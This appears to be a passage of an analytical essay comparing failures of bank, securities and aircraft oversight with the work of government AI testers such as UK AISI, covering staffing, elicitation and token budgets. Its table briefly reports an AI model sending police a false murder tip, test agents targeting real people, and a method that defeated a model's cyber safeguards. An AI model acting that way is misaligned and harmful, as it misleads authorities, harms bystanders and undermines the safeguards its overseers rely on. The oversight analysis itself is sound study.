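Bank studies rarely distinguish examiners who know too little from those who are too busy. Studies of patent examiners come closer to separating the two. A patent examiner searches earlier patents and publications to decide whether an invention is new and not obvious. US law presumes that an application qualifies, so an examiner who cannot find a reason to reject it is expected to grant the patent. Ignorance and haste therefore both lead to approval. The same would be true of an AI overseer if developers could release any model it had not objected to.

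Righi and Simcoe (2019), in *Patent examiner specialization*, tested other researchers' assumption that the US patent office assigns applications to examiners at random within each area of technology. If it did, the mix of applications would differ between examiners only by chance. Righi and Simcoe found much larger differences, even when they used the text of the applications to compare inventions within narrow technical categories. Examiners specialise, and the more specialised ones grant fewer patents. An earlier version of the study also found that specialists make applicants narrow their claims more.

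A specialist presumably knows where to look for an earlier invention that a generalist would miss. But the patent office does not assign applications at random, so specialists may simply receive weaker ones. This is a real concern because, in the published study, the breadth of an application's claims and the number of related filings for the same invention were not randomly spread across examiners. Righi and Simcoe also found less specialisation in computers and software than in other fields, so there is least evidence in the area nearest to AI. Specialists may also not be up to date, since someone who has examined the same type of machine for twenty years is highly specialised whether or not they have kept up with the latest designs.

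Lemley and Sampat (2009), in *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, found that more experienced examiners grant more patents. They may have become lax, or better at recognising a good invention. But they also have less time. Each promotion reduces the hours allotted to an application by 10% to 15%, so the most senior examiners have about half as long as the most junior.

In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?*, Frakes and Wasserman (2017) separated the effect of review time from that of experience by following individual examiners through their promotions. Comparing examiners with their own earlier records removes the effect of lasting differences between people, such as education or temperament. Because the allotted hours drop on the day of the promotion while experience builds gradually, a sudden rise in grants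 at that point suggests that the lost time is the cause. They found that examiners scrutinised applications less after a promotion and granted more of them, and that the additional patents were weaker than average. A promotion might also bring more confidence or less checking by a superior, so lost time may not explain the whole increase.

Frakes and Wasserman put the average examination at 19 hours, which a promotion would cut by two or three. If so small a cut is enough to let weaker patents through, an AI overseer with only a few days to test a model before its release could easily mistake a lack of time for a lack of skill. Hiring a leading researcher would help little if the researcher had no time to try a second method of elicitation.

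An examiner's grant rate still does not show whether the decisions were right. In *Are All Patent Examiners Equal?*, Cockburn, Kortum and Stern used a better standard, a US appeals court's rulings on whether 182 patents were valid. They found no evidence that an examiner's experience or workload affected the outcome. But the sample was small, and the few patents that reach that court are often close cases, so the study could have missed a real effect.

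### Fresh eyes and lost knowledge

Inspectors who stay with one company for years get to know it well, but they may stop questioning what they have accepted before. US rules require the partner who leads a listed company's audit to hand over the role after five years. Researchers can therefore study changes of partner that did not result from a dispute with the client or a problem in the accounts.

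In *On the Economics of Mandatory Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure*, Gipper, Hail and Leuz analysed the US audit regulator's data for 2008 to 2014. The sample covered 3,300 clients and 2,385 mandatory changes of partner, according to CPA Practice Advisor. On average, audit quality did not decline as partners stayed longer with a client, and there was little sign that a new partner's fresh look improved it. The main drawback of a change was that auditors worked more hours after the new partner took over, though their hours fell as the partner got to know the client.

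Audit firms prepared for the handover by having the next partner "shadow" the current one. In an earlier version of the study, Gipper and colleagues found that a partner's early departure or a client's switch to another audit firm caused more disruption than a mandatory change and was more likely to affect quality. An AI overseer could move staff between developers on a fixed schedule, with a few months of overlap, and probably lose little. Replacing a whole team at once would be riskier, because an audit firm keeps its files and most of its team when the lead partner changes, whereas in Little Rock almost nobody was left for new staff to shadow.

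The audit study also leaves out a possible benefit of rotation in AI. Accounting changes slowly enough that the old and new partners probably know much the same methods. A new AI tester who had just worked on another developer's latest model might bring a technique the existing team had never tried.

### Examiners in 2025 and 2026

Correia, Luck and Verner (2025) found in *Supervising Failing Banks* that US supervisors anticipated most bank failures with considerable accuracy. The supervisors' ratings were especially informative shortly before a failure. To test whether supervision also affected outcomes, the researchers used differences in supervisors' strictness during the global financial crisis that did not depend on the banks' condition. They found that stricter supervision made banks recognise more of their losses.

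Physical presence seems to help too. Slides from a February 2026 conference at Columbia University's school of public affairs (Columbia SIPA, 2026) summarise research in which examiners' ratings contained information that was not public, and more of it when examiners worked on site or nearby. If AI oversight is similar, staff who visit a developer and talk to its researchers will learn things that its published reports leave out. But a discussant pointed out in separate Columbia SIPA slides that a bank's treatment can depend on which examiner it gets, and that the new studies cannot establish how strict examiners should be. An AI overseer could check for similar inconsistency by giving two testers the same safety report and comparing their verdicts.

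US bank regulators have meanwhile lost many staff. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) shrank from more than 6,300 employees at the end of 2024 to just over 5,000 a year later, according to American Banker's *FDIC staff reductions raise watchdog concerns*. Its division for large and complex institutions lost more than 20% of its staff. Departures and the prospect of more retirements have also made it harder for the agency to keep examiners.

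These cuts will be harder to learn from than the move to Dallas. They affected banks across the country at once, leaving no obvious comparison group, and regulators were also changing what they asked examiners to do. If bank failures rise in a few years, economists will struggle to tell how much of the increase came from the loss of experience.

### How current an inspector's skills are

Nearly all of these studies measure the effect of having more inspectors, more time or longer service. None directly compares inspectors with current knowledge to equally experienced inspectors with outdated knowledge. The thrift study comes closest, because Congress had only recently allowed thrifts to make many of the loans that later failed. However, the loans were new to thrifts but not to banking, and the study did not record which supervisors understood them best. The share of a state agency's budget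 spent on training is also only a rough measure of how current its examiners' knowledge is, since a course may cover new financial products or rules that have not changed for decades.

In AI, experience is an especially poor substitute for current skill. A bank examiner with ten years' service has seen many bad loans and will probably find the next one familiar, but a tester with ten years in machine learning has worked mostly with systems that nobody now uses. The bank studies cannot show how much that tester's experience would help with a model released last month.

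An AI overseer could run the missing experiment itself. When a developer provides a new model before release, the overseer could randomly give some testers a month to work with it and show it to the rest only on the day of the trial. Both groups would then have the same number of hours to draw out the model's abilities and to check a set of records containing planted errors. If both groups found the same number of errors but the practised testers drew out much more of the model's abilities, the overseer would know to spend its budget for current expertise on elicitation and leave the records to its auditors.

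## Official inquiries into failures of banking, securities and aircraft oversight

Nobody has tested this question by experiment, but governments have looked closely at individual inspectors after disasters. Investigators read the inspectors' emails, compare their notes with the company's records and ask about their reasoning. They can often tell whether an inspector did not understand the business, or understood it well enough but skipped an ordinary step such as asking for a missing report. Hiring frontier researchers might correct a lack of understanding at an AI overseer, but would do little to prevent skipped steps.

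### The London Whale

JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office invested deposits that the bank had not lent out, mostly in safe assets. In 2006 it also began trading credit derivatives, which work like insurance on a company's debt. The buyer pays a yearly fee, and the seller pays out if the company defaults. The office bought this protection so that it would gain when companies got into trouble and the bank's loans lost value. It later sold large amounts of protection too, and in 2012 it lost more than $6 billion. Reporters gave the nickname "London Whale" to the trader who had built up the enormous positions.

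According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the portfolio covered a net $4 billion of debt at the start of 2011, $51 billion at the end of that year and $157 billion by the end of March 2012. At that size, tiny price changes can produce large gains or losses. Suppose a bank has sold five years of protection on $100 billion of debt, and the market fee then rises by 0.01 percentage points. The bank collects $10 million a year less than the protection is worth, a loss of nearly $50 million over the five years.

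Early in 2012 the bank wanted the office to reduce its risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital a bank must hold. The traders added new positions that they expected to offset the old ones, although they could have closed some instead. The additions made the portfolio bigger and riskier and removed its protection against defaults. JPMorgan's position in one contract grew to more than half of the market, so the office could not exit quickly without moving the price against itself.

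The OCC supervised the national bank that made these trades. The OCC and the New York Fed each had dozens of examiners at JPMorgan but none in the investment office's London or New York premises, according to American Banker's *Did JPMorgan Chase Capture the New York Fed and OCC?*. The OCC focused on the office's main investment portfolio, which had grown to $350 billion, but it also received several warnings about the derivatives. The table draws on the Senate report and the Treasury Office of Inspector General's *OCC Needs to Strengthen Supervision of Trading Activities* (2014).

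| Warning | What the OCC's examiners did | What they needed in order to act |
|---|---|---|
| In 2010 they told the office to correct its lack of risk-management policies | Did not check that it had | A diary |
| They had concerns about the internal audit of the office | Planned to look again in 2012 | Auditing skill |
| The portfolio made a windfall gain in November 2011 | Did not ask for an explanation | A question, then enough market knowledge to judge the answer |
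| The office broke its risk limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012 | Did not investigate | Time to read the reports |
| A new model halved the office's measured risk in January 2012 | Did not question it | A question, then modelling skill to find the error |
| Some monthly reports stopped arriving | Did not notice or ask for them | A list of reports due |

An examiner needed no knowledge of derivatives to understand four of the six warnings. The other two, the windfall and the new model, are harder, and they show how much an examiner can learn by asking questions and where the examiner needs help.

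The office that managed the bank's spare cash made about $400 million when American Airlines went bankrupt. Its position would have expired worthless if the airline had lasted another three weeks, and the OCC later described it as "pretty risky". An examiner did not need to have traded derivatives to ask why an office with that job had made so much money. Judging the answer, though, required knowing that a hedge, which exists to offset losses elsewhere, should not normally depend on the timing of one bankruptcy. A bank's risk manager would know that, and so would many experienced examiners. The question is also easy to forget, because supervisors worry about losses and this was a profit.

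JPMorgan's *Report of JPMorgan Chase & Co. Management Task Force Regarding 2012 CIO Losses* (2013) traced part of the fall in the Chief Investment Office's estimated value at risk under a new model to a spreadsheet error. The modeller had intended to divide each change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum, which halved every result. A rise from 100 to 110 therefore came out as about 4.8% (10/210) instead of about 9.5% (10/105). The bank's own model reviewers had approved the model, so effective challenge had already failed inside the bank.

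Finding that mistake took someone who could read the spreadsheet and knew what it should do. But an examiner could have seen that the model needed a closer look by comparing the old and new figures side by side, or by comparing the new ones with the trading results that followed. A bank should lose more than its 95% one-day value at risk on about one trading day in 20. If it did so on five days out of 20, either the model was too optimistic or the bank was very unlucky, because with an accurate model and independent days, five or more such losses would occur in only about one in 400 such periods. An overseer needs only the forecasts and the results to do this calculation.

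Some of the OCC's capital-markets staff were former traders, so former traders would not necessarily have done better than the agency's examiners. The Treasury Office of Inspector General put more of the blame on how the examiners worked. They relied on judgement rather than procedures or checklists when supervising trading. Their handbook covered examinations of particular activities, such as derivatives, but had no comprehensive guidance on monitoring a trading operation from month to month. The inspector general thought judgement alone could lead examiners to underestimate a trading desk's risk.

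The OCC responded with written procedures in March 2014. Examiners would generally review profits, losses and broken limits every day at large, complex trading operations. They would also set a deadline for each fault they told a bank to correct and check on it every quarter. This routine would very probably have drawn attention to the portfolio in January 2012. But it depends on the figures a bank reports, and the OCC's review concluded that managers at the bank's investment office had not been forthcoming about their strategy. The Senate subcommittee found that the bank left the portfolio's results out of regular reports to the OCC, and that the OCC at first accepted the bank's assurances when it did ask questions.

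### A new team at the New York Fed

In July 2012 the New York Times reported that the New York Fed, which supervised JPMorgan's parent company, had replaced virtually all of its roughly 40 examiners there in mid-2011. Officials told the newspaper that the New York Fed had wanted to strengthen the team and stop it from growing too close to the bank's executives, according to Reuters' *Fed examiner rejig hurt JPMorgan supervision*. Treasury & Risk's *Fed Oversight of JPMorgan Marred by Changing of Guard* (2012) reported that the new examiners lacked a deep understanding of the bank just as the investment office was making riskier bets.

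The newspaper's sources were anonymous, but an official inquiry later confirmed the main point. According to the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *The Board Should Enhance Its Supervisory Processes* (2014), only two members of the old team stayed, and neither had worked on the investment office's governance or market risk. The handover lasted about six weeks, although the new team could still ask the old members questions. Some of the newcomers had never worked at the New York Fed, and others had never supervised a bank. A senior OCC examiner who had joined an established team said it still took about 18 months to get to know JPMorgan. The New York Fed's new team had nine months before newspapers reported the trades, and Fed staff learned how significant the trades were from those reports.

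The New York Fed's earlier JPMorgan team had known enough to be suspicious of the bank's Chief Investment Office. In 2008 it planned a review of the office's trading with the bank's own money. In 2009 a team from across the Federal Reserve recommended a full examination, after many of the office's market-risk staff had changed. In 2010 the JPMorgan team planned to examine the office's governance and appetite for risk. None of these examinations happened, because the financial crisis had stretched the staff, JPMorgan looked healthier than other large banks, and head office had other priorities. The New York Fed never explained its concerns to the OCC, and one official described "turf battles" between the two agencies.

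It is hard to blame the loss mainly on the change of staff. The old team had passed up three chances to examine the office, and the Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General could not predict whether any of those examinations would have found the weaknesses. The newcomers did not know that their colleagues had been worried. The supervisors lent to the Dallas district had managed without such knowledge, but at JPMorgan the danger was in an office whose main job was to be cautious, so someone had to remember why it deserved a second look. An AI overseer could easily preserve such knowledge by recording each suspicion about a developer and the reason nobody had yet followed it up.

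The New York Fed also seems to have been short of specialist skill. When investigators asked about the investment office, staff repeatedly referred them to one colleague. Another examiner said it was not obvious what to look for in certain reports. The inspector general thought that overseeing such complex derivatives took specialised expertise and recommended that the New York Fed consider hiring more experts in market risk and modelling. The Fed agreed that it might need them. The examiner's remark is the clearest evidence in this case for subject knowledge, because a reminder to read the reports is not enough for someone who does not know what to look for in them.

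Better knowledge of derivatives would not have helped some examiners. ProPublica's *Secret Tapes Hint at Turmoil in New York Fed Team Monitoring JPMorgan* describes examiners at the bank who complained that their superiors had stopped them from doing their jobs, and some who asked for transfers.

The New York Fed may also have been right to concentrate on other things. The new team spent much of the winter of 2011–12 testing whether JPMorgan had enough capital to survive a severe downturn. The test indicated that the bank could withstand losses about four and a half times as large as the Whale's. JPMorgan earned $21.3 billion in 2012, and any overseer deciding where to send its few specialists would have taken the bank's financial health into account.

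### Madoff's missing trades

Bernard Madoff ran a respected share-dealing firm in New York and a fund-management business that was a Ponzi scheme. When clients withdrew money, he paid them from other clients' deposits. When he confessed in December 2008, the clients' statements showed about $65 billion, most of which had never existed.

In 2009, the inspector general of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published *Investigation of Failure of the SEC to Uncover Bernard Madoff's Ponzi Scheme*. The SEC had received six substantial complaints about Madoff's business since 1992. It had carried out three examinations and two investigations, but never confirmed with an independent party that he was making the trades he claimed.

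SEC investigators could easily have checked whether Madoff held the shares he claimed. The Depository Trust Company keeps central records of who holds most US shares, and in 2006 Madoff gave the investigators his account number there. He later told the inspector general that he had thought he would be caught, but nobody compared the account with his claims. On one date the inspector general examined, a single fund supposedly held about $2.5 billion of shares through Madoff, while the account held less than $18 million. In an earlier examination, SEC staff had drafted a letter asking the brokers' regulator for trading data but decided not to send it because the data would take too long to review. An expert hired by the inspector general concluded that the data would have exposed the fraud.

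Auditors learn early to confirm a claim with someone who has no reason to lie. Checking that shares exist in this way takes no trading experience, only the knowledge that a central depository exists and that real shares would be recorded there. Similarly, when a developer states how much computing power it used to train a model, an AI overseer can ask the cloud company that rented out the chips.

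Many of the SEC's staff were inexperienced. One examination team consisted of lawyers who knew litigation better than share and option trading, and examiners said they had received little or no training. The team's existing knowledge may have made the examination worse. It looked for front-running, in which a broker trades ahead of its clients' orders to profit from the price change, because that was its area of expertise. Madoff's fund business placed no orders that anyone could have traded ahead of. An overseer whose staff all come from the same kind of frontier research could similarly examine the dangers they know best and miss a simpler one.

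Harry Markopolos had the market knowledge that the examiners lacked. He managed options portfolios at a Boston investment firm that wanted a product to match Madoff's returns. He later told Congress that he had suspected fraud within five minutes of seeing the figures and had needed about four hours of modelling to prove it to himself. He complained to the SEC several times, and his best-known complaint, *The World's Largest Hedge Fund is a Fraud* (2005), listed about thirty warning signs, including a record of only seven small monthly losses in fourteen and a half years.

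One of the signs was the number of options that Madoff's strategy would have needed. Madoff said that he bought shares from the S&P 100 index, sold call options that gave up gains above a certain level, and bought put options that limited the losses. Each exchange-traded contract covers 100 times the value of the index, so with the index at about 560 in late 2005, one contract protected about $56,000 of shares. Markopolos thought that Madoff managed at least $20 billion, which would have taken nearly 360,000 put options and as many calls. Markopolos argued that not enough of these options existed.

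Madoff could instead have bought options privately from banks. Markopolos answered that the banks would have had to protect themselves in the same small market, and would have charged Madoff too much for the strategy to earn what he reported. Seeing this requires knowledge of how dealers work. Anyone could look up the number of contracts on the exchange and do the multiplication, but a novice would probably have been satisfied if Madoff had replied that he traded privately. Madoff actually told examiners that the strategy no longer used options, and they did not test that claim thoroughly either.

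Markopolos's knowledge of the market gave him reason to suspect Madoff, and checking the depository's records would have settled the matter. He could not demand those records, so he had to persuade officials who could. Staff in the SEC's Boston office took him seriously, but the New York investigators who received the complaint were sceptical of him from the start and never fully appreciated his argument. Their investigation ended with Madoff agreeing to register as an investment adviser. A colleague who understood options might have changed that by telling them which of the thirty warnings was close to conclusive. They could also have caught Madoff without knowing why his strategy was impossible, by following a rule that examiners always confirm a fund's assets with a third party.

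The SEC's later reforms included both remedies. Examiners now routinely contact third parties to verify that clients' assets exist, and the agency has recruited specialists with industry experience.

A check like Markopolos's is also possible in AI. Suppose a developer reports that it ran 200 long tasks ten times each, over a weekend, on 20 machines that each handle one attempt at a time. A tester who has recently used a similar model might know that one attempt takes about five hours. At that rate, the developer would have needed 10,000 machine-hours, but 20 machines supply only 960 in two days. An auditor without that knowledge could still find the discrepancy in the logs, but might not have thought to open them.

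### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies US aircraft, employs engineers and test pilots, so its inspectors are much closer to practitioners than the SEC's lawyers were. Its failure over Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when an agency's staff could understand a design but do not receive the details.

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time for the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. When that sensor failed, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

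The FAA commissioned the Joint Authorities Technical Review from specialists on its own staff and at NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The review's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that the FAA knew too little about the MCAS flight control software, and was too little involved in assessing it, to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. Boeing had spread information about MCAS over several documents and had not presented the software to the FAA as one complete function. Boeing had also changed the software during development without updating every document.

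*Flawed analysis, failed oversight* (Gates, 2019), published in the Seattle Times, described the most important change. In Boeing's safety analysis, MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 0.6 degrees at a time, but the final version could move it by 2.5 degrees. The stabiliser could travel a little under five degrees nose-down. If the pilots did nothing to reverse the movements, the final version could push it that far in two activations instead of about eight.

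An auditor who compared the safety analysis with the flight-test records could have noticed that the two numbers differed. It took an engineer to see why the difference mattered, because an engineer would know that MCAS could activate again after the pilots had corrected it, and would ask whether the stabiliser might overpower the pilots' controls. The FAA had such engineers, and the review team thought they would probably have demanded a special analysis if they had been fully aware of how MCAS worked, because Boeing was using the stabiliser in a new way. That analysis would probably have revealed the danger.

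Delegation was one reason the FAA knew so little. The agency has long authorised manufacturers' employees to carry out checks on its behalf, because it lacked the resources to do them all. It used to appoint these people individually, but from 2009 it let Boeing choose them, and they reported to Boeing's managers. As the FAA handled fewer of the details, its engineers had fewer chances to notice a change like the one to MCAS and ask about it. The review team found signs that some of Boeing's authorised employees had faced undue pressure, and it recommended that they be able to talk directly to FAA engineers without fear of punishment.

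Boeing also withheld information. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic, according to the House transportation committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing's safety case assumed that pilots would react within four seconds, and the company did not tell the FAA about the test. In a 2021 agreement with US prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA officials who decided how much training the MAX's pilots would need. Even an inspector with current engineering skill is at a disadvantage if the company leaves out a worrying result. But an engineer might have asked how Boeing knew that pilots would react within four seconds, and requesting the records of every simulator session on the subject would have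 been an ordinary audit step.

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that can move an aircraft's controls without the pilot's command, and about significant changes to those systems. Before delegating work on a new and critical design feature, the FAA must review the assumptions behind it, including how pilots are likely to respond. The FAA must also approve each employee who acts on its behalf, and managers who interfere with these employees face penalties. Congress authorised $27 million a year for three years to recruit and keep engineers, inspectors and specialists in fields such as software and human behaviour.

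The law therefore tried to restore both the flow of information and the skill to use it, but the FAA still relied on paperwork. In January 2024 a panel blew off a 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted four bolts. Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, told a Senate committee that June that the agency had been too hands-off, focusing too much on auditing documents and too little on inspecting the work. An inspector doesn't need expertise in aircraft design to see that a bolt is missing, but does need to be at the factory.

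AI developers' own staff already run most of the safety tests on frontier models. If an overseer comes to rely on their reports, its testers could lose their first-hand knowledge of the models in much the same way. It could guard against this by running a few important tests itself at each release, including some that the developer has already marked as passed.

### Silicon Valley Bank

When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its examiners had already documented much of what was wrong. The *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank*, published the following month by Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, reported that the bank had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. The bank had invested short-term deposits in long-term bonds that lost value when interest rates rose. Its managers responded in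 part by changing their assumptions about how long depositors would keep their money there, which lowered the measured risk without reducing the actual risk.

Examiners noticed weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued no formal finding on it until November 2022. They were still preparing to lower the bank's rating for that risk when depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in a day. Barr thought supervisors had not fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew. But they knew enough to act sooner, and Barr described a culture in which they kept gathering evidence before acting. Adding a leading bond trader to the team might have produced another finding without prompting earlier action.

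### Failures seen in hindsight

Investigators see the warnings that preceded a disaster, but rarely see identical warnings that no disaster followed. Suppose a regulator watches 1,000 trading desks, of which ten will suffer a huge loss. Eight of those ten break their limits repeatedly beforehand, but so do 99 of the other 990. An examiner who investigates every desk that repeatedly breaks its limits will open 107 cases to find the eight that are heading for a huge loss. Investigators who later study one of those eight will see the broken limits as an obvious clue, but the examiner could not have distinguished that desk from the 99 others by the broken limits alone.

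Studying only failures also makes it hard to establish their causes. The OCC's thin guidance on trading applied to all the large national banks it supervised, most of which did not lose $6 billion as JPMorgan did, so the guidance alone cannot explain that loss. The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General acknowledged that it had the benefit of hindsight. It did not assess whether the New York Fed had been right to put other tasks first, which would have been hard to do without studying what those tasks prevented. When an examiner talks a bank out of a dangerous strategy, there is no loss to investigate, so nobody learns whether the examiner needed trading experience or only a well-timed question.

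Investigators may also notice most easily when an overseer lacked the skills they have themselves. The inspectors general, who are auditors, recommended better follow-up, documentation and coordination, although the Fed's inspector general also wanted the New York Fed to consider hiring modellers. Markopolos, who came from the investment industry, told Congress that the SEC had too many lawyers and should hire people with long experience of the markets. Each had good evidence. But where either a routine check or a knowledgeable colleague would have been enough, an inquiry can truthfully blame the lack of whichever one its investigators value more.

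An AI overseer could study its own work without waiting for a disaster. Each year it could randomly select some of the models it had not objected to and give the original evidence to a second team that did not know the outcome. If the second team found serious faults, the overseer could check whether the first team had missed them because it left records unread or because none of its members knew how to run the necessary test.

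## What government AI testers do and which of their tasks need current skills

The oldest government AI tester dates from 2023, so none has yet faced an inquiry like those into JPMorgan's examiners. But the testers have published results and one frank account of their own mistakes, and developers publish a system card describing the tests and safeguards for each major model. Together these records show which tasks depended on current skill.

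### Who works there

UK AISI has the largest technical staff. In November 2026 it put the number at over 100, including senior people who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (autumn 2025), about 90 of AISI's roughly 250 staff were technical in August 2025. Most technical posts call for experience in machine learning, preferably with language models. But according to AISI's *Careers* page in June 2026, some of its most valuable hires know more about another field, such as cybersecurity.

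The US centre is much smaller. By October 2026 the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In July, Transformer reported that AISI had more than three times the centre's staff and almost six times its funding. The centre had about $15 million for the year: $10 million from Congress plus half of a two-year loan. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), a November report by the Associated Press, counts only the $10 million, which it puts at an eighth of AISI's budget. Both comparisons imply that AISI's annual budget is between $80 million and $90 million.

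CAISSI has also had trouble keeping leaders. In April the White House removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days, partly because of the administration's hostility to Anthropic. The next director resigned within months, and in November the centre had only an acting director. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that another three senior officials would leave for the White House.

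The EU AI Office has struggled to fill its senior technical posts. In the autumn of 2025 it had more than 125 staff, a budget of €46.5 million and well over 100 responsibilities. It had recruited 27 "technology specialists" the year before but lacked a safety unit head and a lead scientific adviser. Transformer blamed low pay, slow hiring and a rule that staff must be EU citizens. At least two of the office's staff moved to AISI that year. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that overseeing AI agents under EU law takes deep technical expertise, which governments are struggling to provide.

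None of the three seems to publish how many of its staff came from frontier developers or when they left. The date matters because someone who left in 2022 has probably never trained a model much like today's.

### Why the British institute gets more credit

In Transformer's comparison of the two testers, the system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Claude Mythos and Fable credit several vulnerabilities to AISI and none to CAISI. This may not reflect a difference in skill, since both bodies employ former researchers from leading developers.

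The difference in size could account for much of the gap. Suppose AISI found six vulnerabilities. A team with a third of the staff and the same rate of discovery per person would find two on average, and would find none about 14% of the time by chance. A team with a sixth of the money and the same rate per dollar would average one, and would find none about 37% of the time. If two teams found the same weakness, the developer might also credit only the one that reported it first.

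Testers' access to models may matter too. AISI can switch off a developer's misuse filters during a test because developers treat it as a trusted partner. CAISI relies on voluntary agreements, and it is unclear whether they allow it to do the same. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed details of its agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft from its website without explanation.

The administration's order in June that CAISSI stop publishing its model assessments is harder to interpret. OpenAI's April system card for GPT-5.5 has separate sections on cybersecurity evaluations by CAISSI and AISI. A team is unlikely to lose its skills between April and July, so CAISSI's absence from the later findings may reflect what officials allowed it to share. But developers write their own system cards, and an order to stop publishing reports doesn't necessarily stop a developer from crediting CAISSI.

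The April card's sections on the two government bodies also cover how well the model could carry out cyberattacks, whereas a vulnerability is usually a way past the model's safeguards. CAISI may have spent less time looking for vulnerabilities. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that the American testers are less skilled, and AISI's advantages in staff and money are enough to explain most of the difference.

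### Sorting the tasks

The table covers the eight oversight tasks described earlier and adds a ninth, breaking safeguards. Nobody has measured how out of date a tester's skills can be before the results get worse, so the third column contains rough estimates based on the examples.

| Task | Skill in use | How old it could be | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking records | Auditing | Years | Anthropic found a fourth break-in while collecting transcripts for an outside investigator |
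| Repeating a developer's tests | Test engineering and statistics | Months, if the test uses AI agents | Scores on a public test kept rising at ten times the usual computing budget |
| Designing new tests | Knowledge of the danger, and practice with current models | Years for the danger, months for the models | AISI built a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours |
| Elicitation | Practice with current models, tools and budgets | Months | A larger budget raised an estimate of what models could do from 2-hour tasks to 14-hour tasks |
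| Breaking safeguards | Practice at attacking current models | Weeks or months | AISI found a method that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards on every cyber request tested |
| Judging a safety argument | Scepticism about evidence, then experiments on the model | Years for the scepticism, months for the experiments | Anthropic revised its first explanation of three break-ins |
| Investigating incidents | Reading logs, then explaining the model's behaviour | Years for the logs, months for the explanation | Claude sent police a false tip about a murder |
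| Setting thresholds | Knowledge of the harm, and statistics | Years, if someone with current skills runs the tests | AISI's longest time estimates depended on six tasks |
| Foreseeing new risks | Recent experience of many models | Months, and even current skill may not be enough | AISI did not expect its test agents to target real people |

Four of the nine tasks mix durable and perishable knowledge, and in practice two people could share each of them.

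### Elicitation

An unskilled tester does the most harm in elicitation, because nearly every mistake makes the model look safer than it is. The best recent measurements concern the token budget, which limits how many tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) an AI agent can use on a task. Testers usually set this limit to keep tests cheap and comparable.

Until late 2025, raising the token limit rarely changed the result. Agents tended to lose track of what they had done or fail to recover from a mistake, so they wasted the extra tokens. UK AISI and the AI security company Irregular then ran some of their private hacking tests on models released before and during November 2025. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, the models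 succeeded only when the limit rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million.

Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. AISI gives the example of a model that might succeed 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, each adding about 5.4 percentage points. A tester who stopped at 8 million tokens would report about 16%, and one who stopped at 2 million might call the model harmless.

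UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates the length of the hacking tasks that models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models, increasing the budget from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million raised the estimate from about 2 hours to about 14. Earlier AISI research, using the smaller budget, had found that the figure doubled every 4.7 months. Going from 2 hours to 14 takes 2.8 doublings, so testers who kept the smaller budget would have underestimated the models by about 13 months of progress.

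Raising a token limit takes little skill and, at first, little money. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average. At that price, ten attempts at each of 78 tasks would cost about $7,800, which even CAISSI could afford. The tester's contribution is knowing that the limit matters. Someone who last worked with these models in October 2025 would have had good evidence that a larger token budget wasted money, but that evidence was out of date a month later.

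Tools also matter. AISI gave the agents a tool that condensed the history of a long run, because a model can take in only so much text at once. Without a similar tool, a tester who raised the limit could see less improvement. The researchers could not say exactly how much of the gain came from the tools and how much from the models.

Long tasks make money a more serious constraint. An agent needs millions of tokens for a task that would take a person an hour, and billions for one that would take a week. AISI's most expensive run with the 50-million-token limit cost just under $60. At that rate, a task that used a billion tokens would cost about $1,200, and running 50 tasks of that size ten times each would cost $600,000, or 6% of CAISI's yearly allocation from Congress.

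An auditor who has never run an agent can still catch the simplest version of this mistake by asking for the score at several budgets. If the score was still rising at the largest budget, the reported figure is only a lower bound. Irregular proposes another check, the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose ten attempts at $10 each produce two successes, and ten at $50 each produce three. The cost per success rises from $50 to about $167, so the smaller budget looks like better value. But a well-funded attacker might pay for the third success, so the budget with the lowest cost per success is not always the right one for a safety test.

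These checks can also mislead. A score may level off because the model has reached its limit, or because the agent's tools are broken and it is repeating the same failed command. Extra tokens help less on some subjects. On a healthcare test, every model levelled off within its usual budget, and AISI thinks more computing helps most when an agent can check its own work, such as by running code. A tester who had recently watched such runs would be better able to tell why a score had levelled off.

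Even testers with current skills don't always use the largest budget. In May 2026, UK AISI was still estimating its main trend with the 2.5-million limit because a fixed limit made models easier to compare, though it warned that the limit was relatively low. An official who read the estimate without the warning would have been misled, even though the testers knew the limit was low.

### Breaking safeguards

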